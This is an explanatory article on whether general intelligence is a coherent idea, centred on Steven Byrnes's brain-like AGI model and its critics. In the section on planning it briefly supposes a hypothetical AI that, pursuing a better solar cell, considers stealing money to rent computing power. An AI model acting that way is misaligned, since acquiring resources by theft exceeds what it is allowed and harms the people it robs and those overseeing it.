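# The intelligence-denialism debate: whether general intelligence is a coherent idea and whether thinking drives progress

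## What the dispute is about

General intelligence is a broad ability to understand unfamiliar problems and find ways to solve or avoid them. Most people think human adults have it, and several companies are trying to build machines that do too. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether the idea makes sense and how much of human progress comes from thinking. Some critics hold that no such ability exists, or that it requires a body. Others hold that science and technology grew out of tinkering and shared culture and owe little to individual thought. Their opponents answer that people can plainly figure out things that evolution never prepared them for, and that a machine running similar algorithms could do the same.

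Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, combined most of the critics' case into one objection so that he could answer it. The objection appears in the opening post of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", a fifteen-part series first published in early 2022, as Opinion #6 of seven popular opinions on whether anyone will build a machine that thinks the way a brain does. In the July 2024 revision of the post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the objection is a single sentence in which an imagined critic calls brain-like AGI "kinda an incoherent concept" and insists that intelligence requires embodiment, "not just a brain in a vat (or on a chip)". In January 2026 Byrnes added a second sentence, announced in *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* (2026), which says that people get things done by trial and error and by cooperating across a society, "not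 by some abstract 'intelligence'". He also expanded his reply, which had dealt only with bodies, to address societies, though the version in the announcement does not separately answer the point about trial and error.

Opinion #6 is Byrnes's paraphrase of things he has heard, and no named critic has endorsed all of it. Parts of it are easy to find in public debate. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long worked on AI at Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, as The New Atlantis summarises him, holds that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has more than one dimension, and that humans lack general-purpose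 minds and AIs will lack them too. The essayist Venkatesh Rao made two complaints that resemble the two halves of Opinion #6. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), he accused believers in AGI of switching between a modest claim that they can defend and a grand one that they cannot, and added that clever people overestimate the cosmic importance of cleverness.

### The terms

Much of the dispute depends on what "general" means. It can mean "not specific", as in "Boston is in general a nice place to live", or "without exception", as in a general proof of a theorem. Byrnes, who gives these examples, means "not specific". The entry *General intelligence* on LessWrong, the forum that carries his series, illustrates this sense by comparing humans with other animals. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver has an instinct for dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a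 gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The entry also notes that humans are not perfectly general. Universal intelligence would be the ability to do well at every possible task, and no finite system has it.

Confusingly, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the phrase "universal intelligence" in 2007 for something less demanding. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give the formal version:

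$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment from the set $E$ of all environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent does in that environment, and $w_\mu$ is the environment's weight in the total. An agent can score high on this sum and still fail in many environments, so a high score does not amount to universal intelligence in the strict sense. But someone has to choose the weights, which presupposes that success in a desert and success at chess belong on one scale, and many critics deny that they do.

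Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence at least as broad as a competent adult's. Other definitions exist, and in *Unsocial Intelligence* Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart sorted them into a taxonomy and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. The choice of definition can decide whether AGI already exists. In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues wrote in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards" it does, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* brought the claim to philosophers. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen's group had mistaken high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world.

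The machines at issue in that exchange were large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Someone can doubt LLMs without doubting general intelligence. Byrnes, for example, firmly believes in AGI but has a low opinion of LLMs as a route to it. In January 2026 he wrote that they were far from being able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He declines to say where the line between AGI and lesser systems is, saying he has never needed to draw it.

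Byrnes instead expects brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI built on the same main algorithmic ingredients as human intelligence, whether engineers copy those ingredients from the brain or reinvent them. It would not have to simulate individual neurons or be conscious, and engineers could leave out whole parts of the brain, such as the circuits for smell. Byrnes compares this to the work of the Wright brothers, who studied large soaring birds closely and then built a machine whose wings did not flap.

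The critics use the remaining terms. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts on the world. The word also refers to the thesis that intelligence depends on having such a body. Trial and error means producing variants, testing them and keeping what works, with or without knowing why it works. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent.

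### Four claims in one objection

Opinion #6 conflates four claims: that general intelligence is an incoherent concept, that intelligence needs a body, that invention is trial and error, and that achievement belongs to groups. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other three. Some of them are also hard to reconcile with each other.

Suppose that the mind is a bag of separate skills, one for recognising faces, one for grammar, one for finding the way home, with nothing general behind them. Then people who speak of general intelligence are speaking of nothing. Each of those skills might still run perfectly well on a chip in a cupboard, so a critic who denies general intelligence has no automatic reason to think that machines need bodies. (Strictly, an empty concept and an incoherent one are different things. Unicorns do not exist, but anyone can say what a unicorn would be. LeCun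 makes the stronger charge, that the concept "makes absolutely no sense".)

Taken at face value, the embodiment thesis contradicts the charge of incoherence, because if intelligence needs a body, there is such a thing as intelligence. A critic can avoid the contradiction by saying that only bodiless intelligence is incoherent, which the wording of Opinion #6 allows. That position is consistent but much weaker, because the objection would not apply to a robot with the right algorithms. A critic can also say that there are many intelligences, each inseparable from one kind of creature in one kind of surroundings. Oldenburg and colleagues set out this view with some sympathy but openly acknowledge a problem with it. If every way of thinking that suits some creature's niche counts as intelligence, nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

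Trial and error can work without embodiment. For example, a program with no body could invent a radio antenna by proposing ten thousand shapes, testing each in a simulator and keeping the best. The appeal to trial and error is also in some tension with the charge of incoherence. Trial and error has improved ploughs, recipes and drugs, and a critic who uses it to explain invention everywhere has come close to describing a single general-purpose method. That is awkward if the critic also maintains that nothing general is at work. The critic could reply that the method belongs to no particular mind, since a population of dull tinkerers can carry it out together without any of them being broadly intelligent. That reply depends on the claim about groups.

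But groups need not proceed by trial and error. A hundred engineers can design a bridge that none of them could design alone, and because they work from a theory of loads and stresses, they expect it to stand the first time. The achievement belongs to the group, but it depends mostly on understanding. An individual can also rely on trial and error, as a lone castaway does when he tries knot after knot until one holds. The importance of groups also doesn't obviously count against machines, since AGIs could form groups too, as Byrnes points out.

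The claims are separable, so evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others. Even if a machine with no body can reason, the builders of early steam engines may not have arrived at their designs by reasoning. A history full of lucky accidents would bear on how much general intelligence has contributed so far, but not on whether it exists.

### What turns on the answer

The practical stakes are whether machines far more capable than people are a meaningful prospect, and how fast such machines could change the world.

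An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would improve themselves at an accelerating rate, is often drawn as a curve of intelligence over time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that this curve makes sense only if intelligences can be ranked in a single order from less to more. Otherwise there is no quantity to plot, and whatever grows exponentially cannot be intelligence. Kelly challenges the same assumption when he objects to the phrase "smarter than humans".

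A machine could outdo people at programming, persuasion, chemistry and several thousand other things even if nobody had a single scale for ranking it. Byrnes's definition of AGI allows for uneven abilities, and he expects an AGI to be below human level in some respects and above it in others. So even if critics are right that general intelligence is an incoherent idea, they still have to argue separately that no machine will acquire enough particular skills to matter.

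The claims about trial and error and about groups matter more to the question of speed than the other two do. If inventors mostly have to try things and see, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person must still wait for crops to ripen or patients to recover. Faster thinking helps much more if understanding can replace many of the trials. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes people who expect AI to become considerably more advanced but to have a slower and smaller effect on the physical world, because they think the practical value of extra intelligence will reach a limit. He observes that those who expect a large and early effect usually see great danger in it. Byrnes is firmly in this second group. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered, and he finds the implications for governing,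 supervising and testing AI terrifying.

The dispute also matters for regulation. Oldenburg and colleagues distinguish intelligence realists, who see intelligence as one universal capacity that a researcher could measure in any system, from intelligence pluralists, who see it as many capacities with no common measure. In their account, realists tend to favour international coordination on safety standards and rules triggered by how capable a system is, whatever its use. Pluralists prefer rules that vary with the application, as in the European Union's AI Act. Oldenburg and colleagues present this as a spectrum and allow for mixed positions. For example, a person can believe in general intelligence, in the modest sense of a broad ability to figure things out, without believing that octopuses, ants and language models can all be ranked on one scale. Realism is a stronger claim than this, so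 an argument that refutes realism may not refute general intelligence.

### The label "denialism"

"Intelligence denialism" is a hostile term that opponents use for the sceptics' position. Denialism usually means refusing to accept well-established facts, so the label implies that the question is settled. Byrnes used it in his January 2026 announcement, under the heading "More responses to intelligence denialists", where he introduced the enlarged Opinion #6 as another form of "intelligence denialism" (his quotation marks). He does not claim to have coined the term, and its origin is unclear.

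The economist Tyler Cowen had earlier expressed a closely related view. In 2024 he doubted that successive GPT models could scale up their intelligence indefinitely, and suggested that "maybe the universe is not that legible". Mowshowitz called this "superintelligence denialism", in a passage that Joy quotes in *Is the universe legible to intelligence* (2024). Cowen's doubt is about how far intelligence can take a machine in a world that may be hard to understand, and someone can share it while still thinking that general intelligence is real.

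"AI denialism" has a different target. Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies the term to journalism that, among other things, dismisses chatbots as incompetent at basic tasks. His complaint is about how people judge existing products, and someone could share it without having a view on embodiment or the history of invention. People called denialists have objected to the word. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) calls it a smear that portrays thoughtful critics as mentally disordered.

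There are milder names, but none fits exactly. LessWrong's entry on *AGI skepticism* covers people who doubt that AGI will arrive soon. It cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who said that AGI might happen someday but probably not within a couple of centuries, a forecast that assumes AGI is a coherent idea. "Pluralist" suits people who reject a single scale of intelligence, but it leaves out those who dispute the importance of thinking. "Sceptic" is the fairest short word for anyone who denies that general intelligence is coherent, that it can exist without a body, or that it explains what people have achieved.

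## The case for a general ability that machines could share

Believers in AGI usually start from the fact, which sceptics accept, that people have walked on the moon. No human ancestor had to survive in a vacuum, so evolution cannot have given people an instinct for spaceflight as it gave beavers an instinct for building dams. Byrnes generalises the point in his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*. The same brain design that people had on the African savannah later produced farming, science, computers and rockets. Something in that design lets people work out how to do things they were not born knowing.

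Extending the argument from people to machines requires the further premise that the brain works through physical processes that a computer could also carry out. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, dislikes the term AGI but accepts this premise. In *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Byrnes reports that he and Richards fully agree that an AI can do anything a human brain can do. Byrnes therefore treats the brain as an existence proof, an example that shows a thing is possible.

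One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that farming is a poor example. Citing James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, the reader pointed out that hunter-gatherers had long burned land to attract game and encouraged the plants they liked to eat, so farming extended what they already did. If every invention grew that directly out of an older practice, a long enough chain of small extensions might lead from burning brush to building rockets without anyone needing a remarkable mind. But that would not explain why no other animal has got far along such a chain.

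The moon landing proves that some arrangement of matter can do these things. It doesn't prove that the arrangement is simple, or settle whether it amounts to one ability or many. Byrnes's answers to those questions depend on his view of how the brain works.

### A brain in two parts

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part is useful before it has learned anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), he says a part learns from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance would. A blank flash drive is similarly useless until someone stores something on it. He assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume to this class, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. It consists mainly of the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back. The rest, mostly the brainstem and the hypothalamus,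 works from birth, and he calls it the Steering Subsystem.

Genes fix the learning subsystem's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, but they do not supply its content. An artificial neural network starts in much the same condition. Engineers choose its architecture and set its initial weights to random numbers, and its output is useless until they train it.

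The steering subsystem holds the instincts, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or feeling hungry and becoming less fertile when short of food. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, Byrnes compares them to the dull, specific rules in tax software, such as one that always gives customers in Texas a certain form. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead, which often means a bird, and it connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that genes could not have wired this reflex through the visual cortex, because the cortex learns visual patterns during the animal's life, and which neurons will end up storing the blob isn't fixed in advance. In his view this is why vision, taste and smell each have two processing systems in the brain, a duplication that the neuroscientist David Linden had attributed to clumsy evolution.

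The steering subsystem also sends the learning subsystem rewards. The same learning program can master chess or Go depending on what its programmers reward, and Byrnes thinks people and squirrels differ in a similar way. A human brainstem might reward gaining social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, though he says this is oversimplified. He also suspects that any such system needs an innate drive for curiosity, at least early on, because it won't yet have learned that exploring is useful.

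The learning subsystem can plan once it has rewards to aim for. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of Byrnes's work, describes it as the part that models the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will turn out. AI researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning. The learner gets better at earning rewards partly by trying out actions in a learned model before taking them in the world. *Big picture of motivation* recaps one building block, a circuit that learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. Byrnes argues that loops joining many such circuits to the steering subsystem can anticipate good and bad outcomes much further ahead.

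Byrnes illustrates planning with an AI that wants to invent a better solar cell. It realises that its semiconductor simulations would run faster with more computing power, considers renting some, realises that it has no money and considers stealing it. None of this requires an instinct about solar cells. Because the model's content comes from experience, the same machinery can handle subjects that did not exist when it evolved. Byrnes observes that people operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improve within a few hours, without having been bred for the task.

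### How good is the evidence?

Byrnes is quite confident in this model, mainly because he has spent years trying to explain many facts of neuroscience and psychology within its limits and has kept finding explanations that satisfy him. This gives other people little reason to accept the model, since a determined theorist can often find satisfying explanations for a wrong theory. His more specific evidence is easier to check.

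If the cortex does nothing useful at birth, then a newborn's useful behaviour must come from elsewhere. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But researchers disagree about what newborns do. They have argued for decades over whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, or stick their tongues out at anything interesting, such as flashing lights or bursts of music. Studying slightly older babies does not help much, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

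Stronger evidence comes from the fine wiring of the cerebellum, where some 50 billion tiny cells mix the signals arriving nearby. Byrnes thinks the exact mixture is random, because a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify so many connections, and because genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in a comparable structure. Cells further along can't use randomly mixed signals until they learn which mixtures are useful. The argument applies where random mixing occurs, which includes the cerebellum, part of the hippocampus and many, but not all, areas of the cortex.

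Byrnes also compares species by the share of brain volume taken up by the telencephalon, a region made up mostly of the cortex and striatum. The share is 87 per cent in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 77 per cent in certain parrots, 51 per cent in chickens, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. He reads this as a sign that flexible behaviour needs a very large learning subsystem. The order is roughly what one would expect, although chimpanzees are close to humans on this measure and far behind them in achievements such as spaceflight.

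Byrnes admits that his model resembles the "lizard brain" of popular psychology. That older theory, the triune brain, wrongly held that evolution added a thinking layer on top of more primitive ones. Byrnes keeps the division of labour, but on his account the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems.

### The rival view: a mind made of modules

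Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules that natural selection shaped for problems human ancestors faced, such as recognising faces and detecting cheats. Byrnes says that Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, as would Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of human thought.

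The view is attractive because animals learn so fast. A foal walks within hours of birth, before it could have collected much data on walking. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour owes little to clever learning algorithms. He proposed that animals are born with highly structured brain wiring that lets them learn quickly, and that evolution had to compress the wiring diagram because the full version would not fit in the genome. Byrnes complains that arguments like Zador's do not distinguish between parts of the brain. Abilities present at birth are compatible with Byrnes's model if they reside in the brainstem. He already attributes many evolved devices to the brainstem, from fear of heights to a mechanism that directs a baby's attention to faces, so the two sides disagree mostly about the cortex.

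Byrnes argues from the uniformity of the cortex. This single sheet of tissue handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, yet its structure is broadly similar throughout. He infers that every area runs more or less the same learning algorithm on different inputs, much as engineers can train one type of neural network to produce text, images or music. He also cites the gradual transition from the six-layered cortex to an older three-layered kind, since nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes that each left a useful program. However, researchers have mapped 180 distinguishable areas in the cortex. Byrnes treats their differences as variations in settings and wiring, but he says that opinions on uniformity differ.

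Byrnes notes that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms would still learn from scratch by his definition. Such a brain would be closer to the modular picture than to a single general ability, so even conclusive proof of learning from scratch would not establish generality. The case for generality depends on uniformity, which is the more contested of the two claims.

*The Cerebellum Beyond Motor Control* describes a patient known as EG, a highly intelligent lawyer who taught herself Russian and scored in the 98th percentile for vocabulary. At 25 she learned that she had no left temporal lobe, a region most people rely on for language. The right side of her brain had taken over that role. If a language module had to sit in one particular patch of tissue, EG should have struggled to speak at all. A modularist can reply that genes specify the function but its location is settled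 during development, and that the right temporal lobe is very similar to the left. Still, her case is easier to explain if the cortex is flexible.

Even if the modularists are right, the moon landing is just as good a proof of what is possible, since modules could run on a chip too. But the ability may then not be simple, which weakens any hope (or fear) that a small team might find it by chance.

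### Building a brain without understanding one

People who expect brain-like AGI to take centuries often point out how complicated the brain is. Byrnes agrees that it is complicated but gives three reasons for thinking that engineers don't need to understand most of it.

A learning algorithm is far simpler than what it learns. The rules for training a neural network are short, but the trained network contains a mass of detail that no human designed and few can interpret. An engineer who copied the brain's learning rules could let that kind of detail develop through learning. Byrnes thinks engineers can also ignore most of the underlying biology, including the chemistry of neurons, just as someone can train an image classifier without knowing the physics of the chips that run it. An AGI could do without the brain's circuits for smell, and Byrnes argues that it would not need a cerebellum either,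 since people without one can live independently and hold down jobs.

The cerebellum is a striking example because it holds more than half of the brain's neurons. Sarah Constantin's *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* gives a less optimistic account of the same cases than Byrnes does. It reports that people born without a cerebellum are slow to speak and move as children, pronounce words abnormally, have wobbly limbs and show mild to moderate intellectual disability, though many live independently and work. The cases support the claim that broad intelligence can survive without a cerebellum, even though its absence causes impairments. Because these people grew up without one, the rest of their brains may have adapted in ways that an engineer would have to reproduce.

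Byrnes goes further and argues that the learning algorithm almost has to be simple. It can rely only on regularities that hold nearly everywhere, such as the fact that patterns recur and things are made of other things. He can imagine an algorithm based on such principles eventually discovering quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything in the ancestral environment, but he can't imagine a contraption full of special-purpose parts doing it. The argument is suggestive, but what a person can imagine is a poor guide to what evolution could have built. The physicists who discovered quantum mechanics may have used plenty of special-purpose parts, including whatever people use to picture shapes in space.

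He also points to the size of the genome, which has to contain the instructions for the brain. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* draws the opposite lesson. The genome holds a few billion bits, and even after subtracting junk and instructions for the rest of the body, it concludes that the brain's design probably reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that evolution has optimised. Current AI designs look crude by comparison. Both sides have the arithmetic right. The genome has about three billion letters worth two bits each, or some 750 megabytes, which is tiny next to the data a brain takes in over a lifetime but enough to store more than a thousand novels. That size sets an upper limit on the complexity of the brain's design, but a design well under the limit could still take a very long time to work out.

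### Folding proteins and directing traffic

Richards accepts that machines could match or even somewhat exceed human generality. But he said on a podcast that no single system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's visit. He appealed to the no free lunch theorem, a result about performance averaged over all possible problems, but granted that nobody cares about all possible problems. That left his claim resting on an intuition that every learning system has to favor some problems over others.

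Byrnes replies by changing the task. He asks about a system that can *build* one system for folding proteins and another for managing traffic, rather than a system that does both jobs itself. He imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann, as a young man, a computing cluster, thirty years and everything ever published on biology, chemistry, physics and machine learning. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether von Neumann could produce a state-of-the-art program for folding proteins, but maybe he could. He also answers "maybe" to whether von Neumann could build a robot traffic guard if he had a robotics lab and money for technicians, or a factory for new materials if he had land and staff.

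Building a system that predicts how proteins fold and building one that directs traffic involve very similar work, even though the finished skills have almost nothing in common. In both cases, the builders have to learn an unfamiliar field, find out what has defeated other people, decide what to try next and recruit help. Byrnes suggests asking the founder of any successful company to list everything they have had to figure out. He concludes that if von Neumann's brain could do all of this by running certain calculations, a machine could run the same calculations.

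The example defeats Richards's argument, which inferred from a lack of overlap between tasks that no system could do them all. That inference fails if a system can learn or build what it lacks. The example is weaker as evidence that such an ability exists, because the answer to every question in it is "maybe". It also relies heavily on the thirty years and the library. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, learned from a public archive of structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Without that archive, von Neumann would have had to run the experiments himself or pay for them.

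Byrnes argues that a von Neumann-like AGI could get around tasks that would defeat even von Neumann. If it could not write good advertising copy, he says, it could train another AGI modelled on the advertising man David Ogilvy. Richards had anticipated something like this. He said that a society with specialists in art and science is good at both, but wondered how far such an arrangement should be called an AGI. Byrnes would readily call it one. The two men therefore agree more than they seem to. Richards could be right that every individual learner has weak spots, and Byrnes could be right that the whole arrangement has very few. Their remaining disagreement would mostly be about which of these to call an AGI.

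### Copies, speed and size

Byrnes thinks an AGI could surpass even von Neumann, partly because it could copy itself. One copy could hire staff while another looked for a building plot and a third ran chemical simulations. This is the safest of his arguments that machines could far exceed people, because computers can already copy any program, whereas training a human expert takes decades and yields one expert. However, copies of a single mind would share its blind spots, so a thousand of them might be less useful than a thousand different people of the same ability.

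Byrnes estimates that silicon chips are 10 million times faster than the brain. The brain makes up much of the difference by doing a huge number of things at once, but he calculates that even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, an AGI would still think 100 times faster than a person. The 100,000 is a guess that Byrnes intends to be generous, and nobody can say how well the brain's algorithm would run on a chip until someone knows what that algorithm is.

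The most speculative argument is about the quality of thought, and Byrnes says his conclusion doesn't depend on it. A person can hold only so complicated an idea in mind at once and has to work through anything larger piece by piece, which makes connections easier to miss. Byrnes attributes this partly to the limited number of neurons in the cortex. An AGI that ran a similar algorithm at 100 times the size might notice things no human could. As evidence, he notes that researchers who scale up machine-learning systems nearly always find new abilities. This argument is slightly awkward given his view that people expect far too much from scaling up LLMs. He can hold both views if he thinks size improves every algorithm but turns only some of them into general intelligence.

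Byrnes counts far more as intelligence than an exam could measure. His examples of what the learning subsystem picks up over a lifetime include a trick for using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, whatever was in Martin Luther King's head when he composed a speech, and the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. Rao's complaint that clever people overrate cleverness has less force against a definition this broad, because charming a room and running a restaurant both qualify. But if anything that people do well counts as intelligence, the claim that intelligence explains human achievement is nearly empty. Byrnes avoids this problem only because he also claims that a single kind of learning algorithm produces both the salesmanship and the mathematics, which could turn out to be false.

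### "Foom & Doom 1" and its critics

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes forecasts "foom", a very sudden jump in AI ability, because he thinks the core of intelligence is simple enough for a small group to find. He guesses that roughly one consumer gaming graphics card will be enough to both train and run a human-level AGI. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects researchers to need between zero and 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence, an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The equivalent figure in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* is millions of person-years.

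Several readers disputed the argument's premise. One found it incoherent to cite brains as evidence for a core simpler than LLMs, because brains are messier than LLMs. Byrnes can answer that a messy organ may run a simple algorithm, just as a short program can run on a complex chip, but nobody has yet extracted the algorithm to show that it is simple. Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of what the layers of the cortex do.

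Another reader doubted that much remains to discover. Several rival designs for language models perform about as well as the standard one, the transformer, which the reader took as a sign that most improvement comes from scale. Someone else replied that the rival designs might all have reached the same limit because they share the same basic approach, as Byrnes would predict. A third reader thought that the cortex does roughly what transformers do and that LLMs lack something like the brain's other parts. If so, AGI might be an LLM with additions.

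One reader objected to the graphics card claim with a calculation. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so a machine that stored one byte for each would need 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times more than a gaming card holds. The reader called the comparison very rough, and it fails if the brain uses its connections wastefully. But Byrnes doesn't defend his own figure in the essay, so readers have little to weigh against the objection.

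One objection is that if the simple core existed, someone would already have found it, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare, but he names a few, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize and might, for all anyone knew then, have had an elegant proof. Mathematicians proved it with the help of AI in November 2026. These examples show that simple things can stay hidden for a long time, but not that the simple core exists.

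The strongest objection resembles arguments that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has made against sudden jumps. Size, speed and copying could compensate for whatever an AI still lacked before it reached human level, which would make progress look gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that people can remove only slowly, and that he cannot think of one. His reply is honest but not very reassuring, because nobody has seen the algorithm he is talking about, and engineers often discover bottlenecks by running into them.

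### Are language models already general?

Byrnes does not count LLMs as AGI. In June 2025 he also predicted that they would never scale to superintelligence, whatever kinds of data or extra training their developers added. He said that he could be wrong and that he wouldn't argue the point there. He estimated that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance saw LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, so on this question he is in a small minority among believers in AGI. He had not changed his view by 4 December 2026, when he repeated in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes 2026) that the learning algorithm centred on the cortex is different from LLMs and more powerful.

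Byrnes's main reason in *Foom & Doom 1* is that LLMs get nearly all of their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to what people already know. Children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. A reader answered with an experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in which simulated agents with no human language to copy came to use symbols with recognisable meanings. Another asked about training in which a computer checks the answers and rewards the correct ones, since this can teach a model things no human has written down. Byrnes said in 2026 that he already includes such training in what he means by "LLM" and still expects the result to fall short.

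The case that LLMs will hit a ceiling looks much weaker than it did. In the discussion of the essay, a reader who worked a lot with mathematics complained that o3, an OpenAI model of the time, nearly always produced a faulty proof when asked for anything difficult. Within about a year and a half, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes has kept his conclusion but changed his wording. In June 2026 he said he regretted having used the word "plateau", and compared LLMs to chess programs, which improve every year and will never take over the world. On this view, LLMs might keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. Progress in mathematics fits this view, because computers can check proofs but not business plans. But Byrnes has said that he has never published his full case against LLMs and does not intend to, which makes his defence hard to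 assess.

Other believers in AGI think that it has arrived. The *Nature* commentary by Chen and his colleagues defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth (competence in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). LLMs do well by that standard. Byrnes cares more about what a system does when it lacks an ability, so a machine could know a great deal about everything and still fail his test if it could not teach itself something new. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejects the commentary for another reason. He thinks it is circular to judge LLMs by humanlike behaviour when engineers built them to produce it. Byrnes cannot use this argument, because he also judges machines by what they do.

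His favourite test is still whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company without outside help. People have built such companies, he says, but a human race with the abilities of current AI would need angels to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the project on track. One reader wondered whether most humans need similar help. Nearly everyone with a job has a manager who assigns tasks and keeps the work on track, and very few people could build a large company on their own initiative. If those people still have general intelligence, failing the test doesn't show that a machine lacks it.

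## The objection that general intelligence is an incoherent idea

The puzzle about employees and managers arises only if ordinary people have general intelligence, and LeCun denies that anybody does. He thinks human intelligence is specialised, and seems general only because people cannot conceive of the problems they miss. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept meaningless because it names no mechanism. Richards accepts that humans are general to some degree, but objects to AGI on the mathematical ground that no learning method can be good at everything.

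### The no free lunch theorem

Richards's mathematical ground, as *Response to Blake Richards* quotes him, is the no free lunch theorem, which he takes to prove that a system good at literally anything "cannot exist". Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a version of it for search problems. In a search problem, each of a finite number of points has a value, and the searcher wants to find a good value without looking everywhere. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing where to look next, given the values seen so far. The theorem compares any two such algorithms, $a_1$ and $a_2$:

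$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $f$ is a problem, meaning an assignment of values to points. The number of different points the algorithm has looked at is $m$, the list of values it found there is $d_m^y$, and $P$ is the probability of getting that list. The sum over every possible problem is the same for both algorithms, so any score based on the values found also has the same average. A searcher who wants the highest point therefore does equally well, on average, by walking uphill, walking downhill or looking at random.

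A case with three points shows why. Call the points first, middle and last. A function gives each point the value 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions, from 000 to 111. A searcher who wants to find a 1 may look at two points. Whichever two the searcher picks, both hold a 0 in only two of the eight functions, so the search succeeds in the other six. Choosing the second point after seeing the first doesn't help. Suppose the first point holds a 0. The function must then be 000, 001, 010 or 011. The middle point holds a 1 in two of these, and so does the last, so the searcher has learned nothing about the unseen points.

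If values never fall from the first point to the last, only four functions are possible: 000, 001, 011 and 111. The table shows how many of these four have a 1 at the point the searcher checks first.

| Opening look | Four non-decreasing functions | Other four functions | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Middle point | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Last point | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A search that starts at the last point succeeds on its first try in three of the four non-decreasing functions, while a search that starts at the first point does so in only one. The other four functions exactly reverse this advantage, which is why every row adds up to four. But the reversal doesn't affect a searcher who only ever faces non-decreasing functions. This searcher can also learn from experience, since a 0 at the last point means that every point holds a 0 and the search can stop.

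Wolpert and Macready knew this. They showed that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the mix of problems it meets, and they used this result to explain why search methods work in practice.

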